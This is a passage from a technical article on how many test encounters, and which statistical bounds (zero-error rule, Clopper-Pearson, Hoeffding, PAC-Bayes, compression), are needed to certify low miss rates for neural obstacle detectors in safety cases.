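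The sample size is the number of encounters, not the number of images. At ten images per second, 30,000 images are 50 minutes of video. If they show 300 obstacles for ten seconds each, the test contains 300 encounters, and a perfect score shows only that the error probability is below about 1%. Treating the images as independent would give a bound of 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low. Encounters can also depend on one another. Thirty runs past the same dummy on the same afternoon share the same light and weather, so they provide little more information than one run.

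The choice of unit can decide whether a test gives any result. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested car detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, on the public driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. They measured wrong detections among those the system accepted, rather than missed cars, but the sampling problem is the same. When they counted frames, they found that the detectors exceeded some of the target limits at far distance and in rain. Because frames are not independent, the count should use recorded sequences instead. When they counted sequences, neither dataset had enough of them to show that a detector met any of the limits.

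The test data must also have played no part in training. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for obstacles and all others for a clear track. The network missed obstacles in 6 of the 60,000 training images (0.01%, misprinted in the paper as 0.1%) and 52 of the 10,000 test images (0.52%). A safety case based on the training figure would have understated the probability of a miss by a factor of about 50. Conclusions drawn from training data need a correction, which the next section covers.

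With video, developers should assign whole recordings to either training or testing. If they randomly assign individual frames instead, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both sets, and the test partly measures memorization of the training images.

Finally, testers have to count misses separately from false alarms and divide the number of misses by the number of obstacles. The MNIST network classified 98.99% of the test images correctly, but that figure combines both kinds of error and includes many images without an obstacle. About 31% of the images show an obstacle (a 0, 1 or 2), so the 52 misses occurred among roughly 3,100 obstacles. The hazard calculation requires the miss probability per obstacle, which is about 1.7%, more than three times the 0.52% for all images.

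Peleska and colleagues compute a confidence limit only for misses. Following a suggestion in ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, they also count a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath might overlook a hat lying on a table. This stricter count can only raise the measured error, so an upper limit computed from it remains valid.

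### The zero-error rule

Suppose the classifier has error probability *p* and the test contains *n* independent encounters. The probability that it makes no mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than e⁻ᵖⁿ. Testers want a classifier at or above the limit to pass with a probability of at most δ. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ δ and solving for *n* gives the zero-error rule:

*n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ p*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the number of encounters needed is about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 10⁻⁴ requires 29,957 encounters without a miss. The 95% describes the test procedure, which a classifier exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in 20. It is not the probability that the tested classifier is safe, because that would also depend on what engineers knew about the classifier before the test.

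A single detector with a THR of 10⁻⁷ per hour and two demands in 24 hours may miss at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of the obstacles, so the rule requires about 2.5 million encounters. One train would need 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years of continuous operation, to meet that many obstacles.

The driving time needed to meet enough real obstacles is the same at any demand rate. If an obstacle appears only once in 1,000 hours, the limit on the error probability rises to 10⁻⁴ and 30,000 encounters are enough, but the train still needs 30 million hours to meet them. The demand rate cancels out, so the driving time is ln(1/δ) divided by the THR, as long as the classifier is allotted the whole THR and no other barrier reduces the hazard rate. A low demand rate therefore reduces the number of obstacles a developer has to stage, but not the time needed to wait for real ones. A fleet of 1,000 trains could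 collect the hours in three and a half years if all of them carried the same unchanged classifier.

### When the classifier makes some errors

The zero-error rule rejects a classifier after a single miss. The exact binomial limit, which Clopper and Pearson introduced, also works for *k* misses in *n* encounters. It is the error probability *U* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly δ:

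*Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, for i = 0 to k*

If the true error probability were above *U*, the probability of *k* or fewer misses would be less than δ. For *k* = 0 the sum has only one term, (1 − *U*)ⁿ, and the formula becomes the zero-error rule. The MNIST network missed 52 of about 3,100 obstacles, a measured error rate of 1.7%, which gives an upper limit of about 2.1% at 95% confidence.

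Allowing a few misses makes the test longer but makes a good classifier more likely to pass. The next table applies the formula to a limit of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Its last two columns give the probability that a classifier passes if its true error probability is half or a tenth of the limit.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Passes if *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Passes if *p* = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
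| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | over 99.9% |

A classifier with half the permitted error probability fails the shortest test, which has 30,000 encounters, almost four times out of five. A classifier with a tenth of the permitted error probability still fails it about once in four attempts. Developers who plan only for the shortest test are therefore likely to reject a satisfactory classifier, unless its error probability is far below the limit. Once they have a rough estimate of the error probability from development data, they can choose a longer test from the table.

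Testers have to fix the number of permitted misses in advance. Suppose they plan for none, see one miss in the first 30,000 encounters, and then continue to 47,400 in the hope of passing under the second row. Under either row alone, a classifier whose miss probability is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. With both chances, it passes 7.6% of the time, so the testers can no longer claim 95% confidence. They can avoid this problem by planning both stages from the start and dividing δ between them.

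### Hoeffding's inequality

Both methods so far require outcomes that are either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent measurements between 0 and 1, such as the share of images in which a classifier misses a sign during one approach. It bounds the probability that the sample average lies more than a tolerance ε below the true mean.

The derivation takes three steps. Let *Xᵢ* be the measurements and μ their true mean.

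1. For any positive number *s*, Markov's inequality limits the probability that the sum of the differences μ − *Xᵢ* reaches *n*ε. It is at most e⁻ˢⁿᵋ times the expected value of e raised to *s* times that sum.
2. The measurements are independent, so this expected value is a product of *n* factors. Each factor is at most e^(*s*²/8), because each measurement stays between 0 and 1.
3. The resulting limit, e^(−*sn*ε + *ns*²/8), is smallest at *s* = 4ε. Substituting this value gives e^(−2*n*ε²).

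Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for the sample size gives:

*n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²)*

A limit on deviations in both directions replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).

Because the tolerance is squared in the inequality, bounding the probability of a rare error requires a very large test. To establish a limit of 10⁻⁴ from a test without a miss, the tolerance has to be 10⁻⁴, and the formula requires about 150 million encounters, whereas the zero-error rule requires 30,000 for the same claim. The numbers differ because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of values between 0 and 1, and a rare event has a very small spread.

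### The sample size for the aircraft braking aid

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many images the runway-sign classifier needs. The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between the limits of 0.124 for the true error probability and 0.1 for the test, and δ is 0.001. The two-sided formula gives:

*n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 ÷ 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02*

Rounded up, this is the published figure of 26,393 independent samples. Pai acknowledges that this figure is pessimistic and suggests that other methods, such as a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, could reduce it. The table shows how much the exact binomial limit reduces it, assuming that the classifier misses exactly 10% of the test images and δ stays at 0.001.

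| Method | To show *p* ≤ 0.112 | To show *p* ≤ 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, both directions | 26,393 | 6,599 |
| Hoeffding, upper limit only | 23,986 | 5,997 |
| Exact binomial, upper limit only | about 6,500 | about 1,750 |

Only the upper limit matters for safety, because nobody has to reject a classifier that is better than its test result. If only that limit is tested, the exact method needs about a quarter of the samples for the same claim. If the developers also use the whole gap up to 0.124, about 1,750 samples are enough, a fifteenth of the published number.

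Even with a large test sample, a classifier that meets the requirements can be rejected. If its true error probability is exactly 0.1, which the requirements permit, the measured share of errors will be above 0.1 in about half of all tests, whatever the sample size. To pass 95% of the time, the classifier needs a true error probability of about 0.089 with 1,750 images, 0.094 with 6,500 and 0.097 with 26,393. A team whose classifier has a true error probability of 0.095 would therefore have a reason to use the largest of these tests, while a team whose classifier is at 0.05 could use the smallest.

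These numbers refer to independent samples, and the 12 images of one sign don't count as 12 independent samples. If testers take one image from each approach, 26,393 samples require 26,393 approaches. At the same confidence, the zero-error rule needs 34,539 approaches without a missed sign to establish the real objective, a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. With about a third more approaches, the team could test the objective directly, without assuming anything about how misses cluster within an approach. At 95% confidence, about 15,000 approaches would be enough for this direct test.

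Testers can still use all 12 images if they treat the share of misses on each approach as one measurement. Hoeffding's inequality, with *n* as the number of approaches, then gives a valid limit on the average share and so on the error probability per image. It does not limit how often a sign has seven or more misses.

### Dividing the inputs into classes

Gleirscher and colleagues reject simply counting errors in a test sample for their railway detector, because a small error probability requires a very large sample. They propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to open to get every picture in a set. Here each picture stands for a class of images, and two images belong to the same class if a gradual change can turn one into the other without changing the network's classification along the way.

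The test has four steps:

1. Analyse the trained network mathematically to find its classes of "obstacle" images.
2. Draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every known class has appeared at least once. Repeat this many times to estimate the probability of each class and the number of draws needed to cover all of them.
3. Assume that there is one more class, which the network wrongly treats as clear track, and that it has probability *pᵤ*. Calculate how many further draws would reveal it with high probability.
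4. Make these draws. If no such image appears, accept the known classes as complete. If many images fit no class, retrain the network and start again.

If class *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws needed to cover all classes is:

*E = ∫ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx, for x from 0 to infinity*

The product runs over all classes, and the rare classes dominate the result.

This procedure can't reduce the sample size needed for a given limit. The chance that a class of probability *pᵤ* stays unseen in *n* draws is (1 − *pᵤ*)ⁿ, the same expression that led to the zero-error rule. The expressions match because the known classes contain only images that the network recognises as obstacles, so an obstacle image outside all of them is a miss. Finding no undiscovered class in *n* draws therefore means finding no miss, which supports the same limit as plain counting. A limit of 1.2 ×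 10⁻⁶ again takes about 2.5 million draws. These draws only exclude a missing class whose probability is above the chosen *pᵤ*, so they don't prove that the known classes are complete, although the last step might suggest that they do.

Peleska and colleagues developed the test further and no longer claim that it saves samples. Their report also weakens the original objection to plain counting. They expect that no current training method can guarantee an error probability below 1%, and argue that 4% is enough if the system combines several detectors (whether the detectors' errors are independent is a separate question). For an error probability of 4%, a margin of 0.001 and δ = 0.001, they calculate that plain counting needs 367,702 obstacle images.

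Even this number is high because the margin is narrow. If a classifier misses 3% of obstacles in a test, about 3,500 independent obstacles would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that it meets a limit of 4%. The sample size needed depends mostly on the margin between the classifier's miss rate and the limit, which a developer can widen by improving the classifier.

The later version of the class-based test also gives missed obstacles and false alarms their own classes. Since no suitable railway data existed, Peleska and colleagues demonstrated the calculation with invented numbers. They assumed ten types of obstacle and at most two obstacles at a time, which gives 55 combinations. Three classes per combination make 165 classes of misses and 165 classes of false alarms. Misses make up 2% of all images, so each class of misses has a probability of about 0.00012. Covering every class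 takes 52,617 draws on average. To be reasonably sure that each batch covered every class, they used five batches of 90,000 images, or 450,000 in total.

The report compares this total with the 367,702 for plain counting and considers the extra effort acceptable. However, the two totals support different claims, because half of the images in the class-based example contain no obstacle, so missing obstacles in 2% of all images means missing 4% of the obstacles. For a direct comparison, the misses can be counted in the same 450,000 images, ignoring the classes. At δ = 0.001, this gives a margin of about 0.00065. The class-based margin is about 0.0008, because the spread is estimated from only five batches and must be multiplied by 7.17 instead of 3.09. That figure also assumes an unusually small spread between the batches. With the spread normally expected from random sampling, the class-based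 margin would be about 0.0015, more than twice that of plain counting.

The search for an unknown class leads to the same conclusion. In the simulations, a class with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appeared in every batch, while one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ was missing from one of the five batches. Peleska and colleagues conclude that an undiscovered class can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. A class with this probability would be missing from all 450,000 draws about 1.1% of the time, so the claim holds with a confidence of 98.9%. At their usual confidence of 99.9%, the zero-error rule gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the same number of images.

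Their main argument for the classes is now that it is impossible to justify that a random selection of images exercises all the relevant neurons and connections, because a network may not divide obstacles into types as people do. This is a good objection to a test set that experts assemble by hand from types they consider different, but a weaker one to a random sample from the conditions of use. Such a sample represents each kind of input in proportion to its frequency, even if no one knows the kinds, and the binomial limit requires no knowledge of the network's interior.

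Classes can still help developers find gaps in the training data. If a new class turns up late in testing, the data probably lack some kind of obstacle. But the classes don't reduce the work of labelling, because developers can't tell from the network's output alone whether an image belongs to a class of misses. So far the practical evidence is limited to MNIST, where the analysis found only five classes in 60,000 training images. Peleska and colleagues expect that even future railway datasets will need many artificially altered images to reach the required size. Ten altered copies of one photograph of a cow provide less information than ten separate encounters with cows, so the effective sample could be far smaller than 450,000.

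### Reused test sets

A test set loses its value when developers use its results to choose or improve the classifier. Suppose 20 candidates all have an error probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 encounters. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team would then present a candidate that passed by luck as having met the limit with 95% confidence.

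If the team fixes the number of candidates in advance, it can correct for the selection by dividing δ by that number. For 20 candidates, the zero-error rule becomes ln(20 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁴, or about 60,000 encounters, which is only twice the number needed for one candidate. The correction also covers candidates that developers build one after another, as long as they learn only that the previous one failed, so that the next design can't depend on which images caused the failure.

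No such correction works once developers see the missed images and train on them or on similar ones. The classifier can then learn the test images, as the MNIST network learned its training images. Peleska and colleagues require separate training, validation and test data in their method, but their MNIST trial used the same 10,000 images for both validation and testing. This does no harm if nobody changed the network in response to the results, but in a safety case the developers would have to prove that nobody did. Patel and Jung corrected a similar weakness in the conference paper that they extend, which used all frames to select the thresholds for rejecting uncertain detections and left no separate data for testing them. The new paper uses one part of the data to set the candidate thresholds, another to select one of them and a third to test it.

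An assessor can check the records for reuse of the test data. A log of every access to the data shows how many versions of the classifier the team tried, and a search for near-duplicate images or shared recording dates reveals overlap with the training data. The most convincing check is to test the classifier on a fresh sample that the developers have never seen. If the classifier meets a limit of 10⁻⁴, it should miss no more than three obstacles on average in 30,000 new encounters. The probability of eight or more misses would then be at most about 1.2%, so that many misses after a perfect score on the old set would strongly suggest reuse or a change in conditions.

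### Errors in the labels

Labels determine what counts as a miss, and some labels are wrong. If a labeller marks an obstacle on an empty track, the correct answer "clear track" counts as a miss. With one such mistake per 1,000 labels, a test of 30,000 encounters contains about 30 false misses. Even a perfect classifier would then receive an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻³ on its miss probability, too high to show that it meets a limit of 10⁻⁴. Because these mistakes make the classifier look worse than it is, developers have a strong incentive to find them.

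The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A labeller may overlook a grey branch at dusk and mark the track as clear. If the classifier also misses the branch, label and answer agree, and the miss never enters the count. Such mistakes probably coincide often, because small, dark and distant obstacles are difficult for both people and networks. In the worst case the classifier misses every obstacle that the labellers overlooked. If *q* is the share of overlooked obstacles and *U* the upper limit from the labelled ones, then:

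*true miss probability ≤ (1 − q) · U + q*

With *U* = 10⁻⁴ and *q* = 0.001, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the limit. Adding more encounters does not help, because *q* stays the same.

Testers often check labels only where the classifier disagrees with them. This removes false misses, where the label wrongly reports an obstacle, but leaves all the hidden ones, where both label and classifier overlook a obstacle that is there. The measured error therefore falls while the true error stays the same. A fair check also includes a random sample of the cases in which label and classifier agree, and the person who checks this sample shouldn't know the classifier's answer. Because a second person may overlook the same obstacle, a different source of information is better. Testers can use a log of positions for staged obstacles, and another sensor or an inspection of the line for others.

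Sometimes a recording alone isn't enough to determine whether the detector or the label is wrong. Patel and Jung show a KITTI frame in which the detector reports a car where the dataset has none, and they note that an unlabelled object could be there. For a limit near 10⁻⁴, the check on the labels has to be almost as large as the test. By the zero-error rule, showing that labellers overlook fewer than one obstacle in 10,000 takes about 30,000 obstacles with independently recorded positions, all correctly labelled.

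## What can be guaranteed from the training data

Developers cannot train on the encounters they keep for testing. The generalisation error bounds on which Kaindl and Kramer built their proposal would avoid this cost, because developers compute them from the training data:

*true error ≤ training error + correction*

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that training could have selected, for example every network with a given layout, has an error probability no greater than its error rate on the training examples plus a correction. The correction grows with the complexity of this set of classifiers and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. For large neural networks, it is still far too large to establish the low error probabilities that safety requires. An independent test can establish them with many fewer examples.

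The correction is necessary because training selects a classifier for its performance on the training examples, whereas the binomial limit and Hoeffding's inequality assume that developers fixed the classifier before they drew the sample. The sample-size formula for the braking aid has no term for this selection, so it does not support Pai's suggestion to use it for the size of the training set as well, which would again give 26,393 images. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, describe an experiment that shows how misleading the formula can be when applied to training data. They gave random labels to 55,000 images of handwritten digits and trained a network on them. The network was wrong on 0.7% of the training images and 50.8% of the test images, no better than tossing a coin. If Hoeffding's inequality applied to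 training data, a gap of more than 1.2 percentage points would have had a probability below one in a million.

### Counting the possible classifiers

The simplest correction covers a finite number *N* of classifiers. For one classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a true error more than ε above the measured one to e^(−2*n*ε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of *N* classifiers is at most *N* times as high. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for *n* gives:

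*n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2ε²)*

Because the limit holds for all *N* classifiers at once, it also holds for whichever one training selects. The same argument, with *N* = 20, justifies dividing δ among 20 candidates that share a test set.

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, so there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22.2 million. For a tolerance of 0.01, the formula requires 22.2 million ÷ 0.0002, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹ independent examples. The confidence level hardly matters, since δ = 0.05 adds only 3 to the 22.2 million. With Pai's tolerance of 0.012, the training set would need about 77 billion images instead of 26,393.

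If the selected classifier makes no training errors, the zero-error rule requires fewer examples, *n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ *p*. Establishing an error probability of 10⁻⁴ would still take 2.2 × 10¹¹ examples for a network of this size.

The same formula is practical when developers choose among only a few options. Suppose the network in the braking aid is finished and they only want to choose how many of the 12 images must show the sign. There are 12 possible thresholds, and ln 12 is about 2.5, so if they use the same approaches to choose the threshold and to test the objective, they need about 27,400 approaches without a missed sign instead of 15,000.

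### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting classifiers is wasteful because it distinguishes two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight, even if they classify every image alike. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, instead depends only on how the classifiers label inputs. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labelled, unless the points lie in a row, but no set of four points can be separated under every labelling. Straight lines therefore have a VC dimension of three.

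The correction is useful only if the number of examples is well above the VC dimension, which for a neural network is typically at least the number of weights. The digit images have 784 pixels each, so a network with only 72 units in its first layer has more weights than Dziugaite and Roy had training images. The tightest known upper limits on the VC dimension of their networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million. The resulting bounds are vacuous, meaning that they are at or above 100%.

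Rademacher complexity takes the actual training inputs into account. It measures how well the best classifier in the class can match labels assigned to those inputs by coin toss, averaged over many rounds of tosses. A class that can match any labels has the highest possible complexity, and large networks come close to this. Dziugaite and Roy cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which networks learned random labels almost perfectly on large image collections, with little extra computing time. Theorists can reduce the complexity by considering only networks with small weights, but the bounds Dziugaite and Roy computed this way for networks trained in the ordinary way were vacuous too.

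The random labels also show that no correction based only on the network's layout and the training images can give a useful bound. A network with the same layout, trained on the same 55,000 images with the correct labels, had a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%. The correction would be the same for both networks. It has to be about 50 percentage points to hold for the network trained on random labels, which makes it useless for the one trained on correct labels. A useful bound must therefore depend on the particular network that training found.

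### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do depend on it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Before seeing the data, developers choose a distribution called the prior, *P*. It might spread each weight around its random starting value. After training they choose another distribution, the posterior *Q*, usually centred on the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

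*KL(Q‖P) = average of ln(Q(w) ÷ P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q*

The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and is zero if the two distributions are identical. The prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the weights. A poor prior loosens the bound but leaves it valid, as long as nobody adjusted the prior to the examples used to compute the bound.

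The tightest standard version also needs a divergence between two error rates *a* and *b*, written in small letters:

*kl(a‖b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))*

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every posterior at once:

*kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ n*

The error of *Q* is the average error of the networks drawn from it. The highest true error that satisfies the inequality is the bound, which a computer can find numerically. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from this version, which Langford and Seeger introduced and Maurer improved. The proof takes four steps:

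1. Take a network chosen before the data. The quantity e^(*n*·kl(training error‖true error)) is large only if the data are misleading about this network. Averaged over all the datasets that could have been drawn, it is at most 2√*n*.
2. Developers choose the prior before the data too, so the average of this quantity over all networks in the prior obeys the same limit. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this average exceeds 2√*n*/δ is at most δ.
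3. For any posterior, the average of *n*·kl over *Q* is at most KL(*Q*‖*P*) plus the logarithm of the average over *P* from step 2. The divergence is thus the price of moving from the prior to the posterior.
4. The function kl is convex, so the kl between the two average error rates is no larger than the average kl. Dividing by *n* gives the bound.

### What it takes to certify one error in 10,000

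Suppose the developers want to certify an error probability of 10⁻⁴ with δ = 0.05, and the posterior makes no errors on a million independent training examples. Then kl is −ln(1 − 10⁻⁴), or almost exactly 10⁻⁴, and multiplying it by the number of examples gives 100 nats. The confidence term, ln(2 × 1,000 ÷ 0.05), takes up 10.6 of them, which leaves about 89 nats for the divergence.

For a network with a million weights, 89 nats is very little. If training shifts the centre of each weight's distribution but not its spread, a shift of *d* standard deviations adds *d*²/2 nats to the divergence, so each weight can move by only about 1.3% of a standard deviation. The smallest divergence Dziugaite and Roy obtained on their digit data was 5,144 nats, 58 times the limit. If that divergence stayed the same and there were still no training errors, certifying a bound of 10⁻⁴ would take about 52 million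 examples.

Even if the posterior is identical to the prior, meaning that nothing was learned from these examples, the confidence term requires about 94,000 of them. An independent test requires about 30,000 for the same claim.

### From a randomised classifier to a single network

The bound covers a randomised classifier, which draws new weights from the posterior for every input. An obstacle detector would normally use one fixed network, so its developers need a further proof to cover that network.

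By Markov's inequality, a network drawn from the posterior has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having an error probability more than 20 times the average. Developers who draw one network and keep it would therefore have to certify an average of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to be 95% sure that its error probability is at most 10⁻⁴. A million examples are not enough, because the total allowance would be only 5 nats and the confidence term alone exceeds 10. García-Pérez and colleagues mention sharper methods for single draws but do not study them.

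A majority vote over the whole posterior weakens the guarantee less. If the majority is wrong on an image, at least half of the posterior is wrong on it, so the randomised classifier fails on that image with probability at least one half. The vote's error is therefore at most twice that of the randomised classifier. To guarantee an error of at most 10⁻⁴ for the vote, the developers have to certify 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the randomised classifier, which reduces the permitted divergence from 89 to 39 nats. But the system would have to run many networks, and a vote among a small sample of them only approximates the vote that the proof covers.

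Most developers would prefer to use the network at the centre of the posterior. This network often has a lower error than the average over the posterior, but no general rule bounds its error in terms of that average.

Computing the training error of the posterior also introduces uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible weights, so Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks and used their average error, with a separate confidence limit on the estimate. Even if none of these networks made a mistake, their formula would give an upper limit of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ on the training error. In the case with a million training examples, this would reduce the permitted divergence from 89 to about 17 nats. Drawing more networks would recover most of the difference, which requires more computing time but no more data.

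### Compression bounds

If developers can store their trained network in *b* bits, using a code they chose before seeing the training data, it is one of at most 2ᵇ networks. The counting argument then applies with ln *N* = 0.69 · *b*, however many weights the original had. The bound covers the network recovered from the compressed file, which may behave differently from the original. If the recovered network's training error is still low, developers can install it instead, so that the bound covers the network in use.

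The best bound Kaindl and Kramer could cite was a compression bound that Arora and colleagues published in 2018, and it was still orders of magnitude too loose. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes by pruning networks and randomising the weights.

The next table shows the limit that can be certified at 95% confidence when the classifier makes no errors on a million training examples, and how many encounters an independent test would need to certify the same limit.

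| Limit on the error probability | Divergence permitted by PAC-Bayes | File size permitted by compression | Independent test without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 105,000 nats | 19 kilobytes | 30 encounters |
| 10⁻² | 10,000 nats | 1.8 kilobytes | 300 encounters |
| 10⁻³ | 990 nats | 180 bytes | 3,000 encounters |
| 10⁻⁴ | 89 nats | 17 bytes | 30,000 encounters |

A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up four megabytes. Compressing it to 19 kilobytes might be possible for an easy task, but no useful image classifier fits into 17 bytes. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can therefore work for limits of several per cent, but a limit near 10⁻⁴ leaves almost no room to encode what the network has learned.

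### The certificates computed since 2017

Dziugaite and Roy were, to their knowledge, the first to compute non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. Langford and Caruana's earlier attempt, in 2001, used networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained ordinary networks to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution and adjusted its centre and width to minimise the bound. This widens the distribution wherever a weight can vary without causing errors, because a wider posterior diverges less from the prior. The table shows their networks with the lowest and highest bounds, and the network trained on random labels.

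| Network | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, randomised network | Divergence in nats | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The first bound can be checked by hand. The divergence and a few small terms add up to about 0.094 nats per training image, the randomised network has a training error of 2.8%, and solving the kl inequality gives 16.1%. This was a theoretical advance because the bound distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has memorised random labels. But it is of little use to a safety engineer, because limits computed from held-out images were around 3%. For the ordinary network, which is nearly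 twice as accurate as the randomised one, the test set gave a limit of about 2.3%.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, reported much tighter bounds on digits and non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. One improvement was a training objective that stays close to the kl inequality when errors are rare. They also learned the prior from one part of the data and computed the certificate on the rest, which keeps the bound valid and usually brings the prior much closer to the posterior. Their aim, which they call self-certified learning, is to use all the data for the classifier and need no test set. But they certify only the randomised network, and report test errors for the central network and the ensemble.

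García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on difficult tasks, PAC-Bayes with a learned prior becomes an ordinary split into training and test data. On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a posterior that hardly differed from the prior and performed no better. In that case the first part of the data trains the classifier and the second part only tests it, so the PAC-Bayes bound is a test bound with a larger confidence term. The objection is strong because learned priors produce the tightest certificates.

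García-Pérez and colleagues therefore use priors that have seen no data. They claim the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but given the certificates from 2020, this can only be true for data-free priors. Non-vacuous is a low standard, because any bound below 100% qualifies. They acknowledge that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set.

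Their main technical contribution is a set of tighter explicit formulas. If *e* is the training error and *K* the right-hand side of the kl inequality, one of them is:

*true error ≤ e + K + √(2eK)*

For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, the new formula gives 19.5%, compared with 24.5% from the classic formula *e* + √(*K*/2). The relative difference is much greater when errors are rare. With no training errors and *K* = 10⁻⁴, the new formula gives 0.01% and the classic one 0.7%. However, developers can always solve the kl inequality numerically for the final certificate, so the new formulas help mainly as training objectives. They cannot reduce the divergence of a given posterior, and that divergence is the main obstacle at low error probabilities.

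### Ranking models and bounding their errors

The bounds were too loose to use directly, so Kaindl and Kramer turned to a large comparison of measures that might predict how well a network generalises. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compares 40 measures using more than 10,000 trained networks. The main experiment varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values each, which gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Nearly all of them had a training accuracy above 99%, but their test errors differed widely.

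They tested how often each measure correctly ranked two networks by generalisation gap, the difference between true and training error. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. They also calculated an average over pairs of networks that differ in only one setting, so that a measure could not score well just by correlating with, say, network depth.

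| Measure | Overall correlation | Average for one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Original sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Original PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound, based on the norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

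The best measure reflects how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error rises to 10%. Networks that tolerate larger changes tend to generalise better. The measure is a ratio taken from a bound, although Kaindl and Kramer describe it as a bound itself. Jiang and colleagues note that the complete bounds that account for weight size did not improve on the original PAC-Bayes measures.

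A measure that ranks networks well is not necessarily an upper limit. Halving all its values leaves the ranking unchanged but can turn a valid bound into a false one. Conversely, the spectral bound is proven, yet it orders about three out of four pairs of networks the wrong way round. A hazard calculation needs a proven limit and does not use the ranking. However, Jiang and colleagues write that almost all existing bounds are vacuous on current deep learning tasks.

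Even for choosing models, the evidence is modest. The best measure has an overall correlation of 0.484, which means it orders about 74% of pairs correctly. The last row of the table shows the true gap with some noise, which is also what a small validation set gives. If a network errs on 15% of images, about 320 held-out images give noise of 2 percentage points. A set that size would order about 86% of all pairs correctly, although the best measure does slightly better when only one setting changes at a time. With about 50 images, the noise would be 5 points and the overall correlation 0.438, close to the best measure's.

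Later work makes the result less certain. *In search of robust measures of generalization* argues that the method of Jiang and colleagues can hide both failures and successes of a measure. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) again found measures of this kind to be the best overall, but many of the measures tested failed completely for at least one pair of model groups. A good average therefore does not guarantee that a measure will work for a developer's next model. Researchers are still examining the basic relationship. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats sharpness and complexity as a pair, without assuming a formula that combines them.

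### When a training-data bound is worth computing

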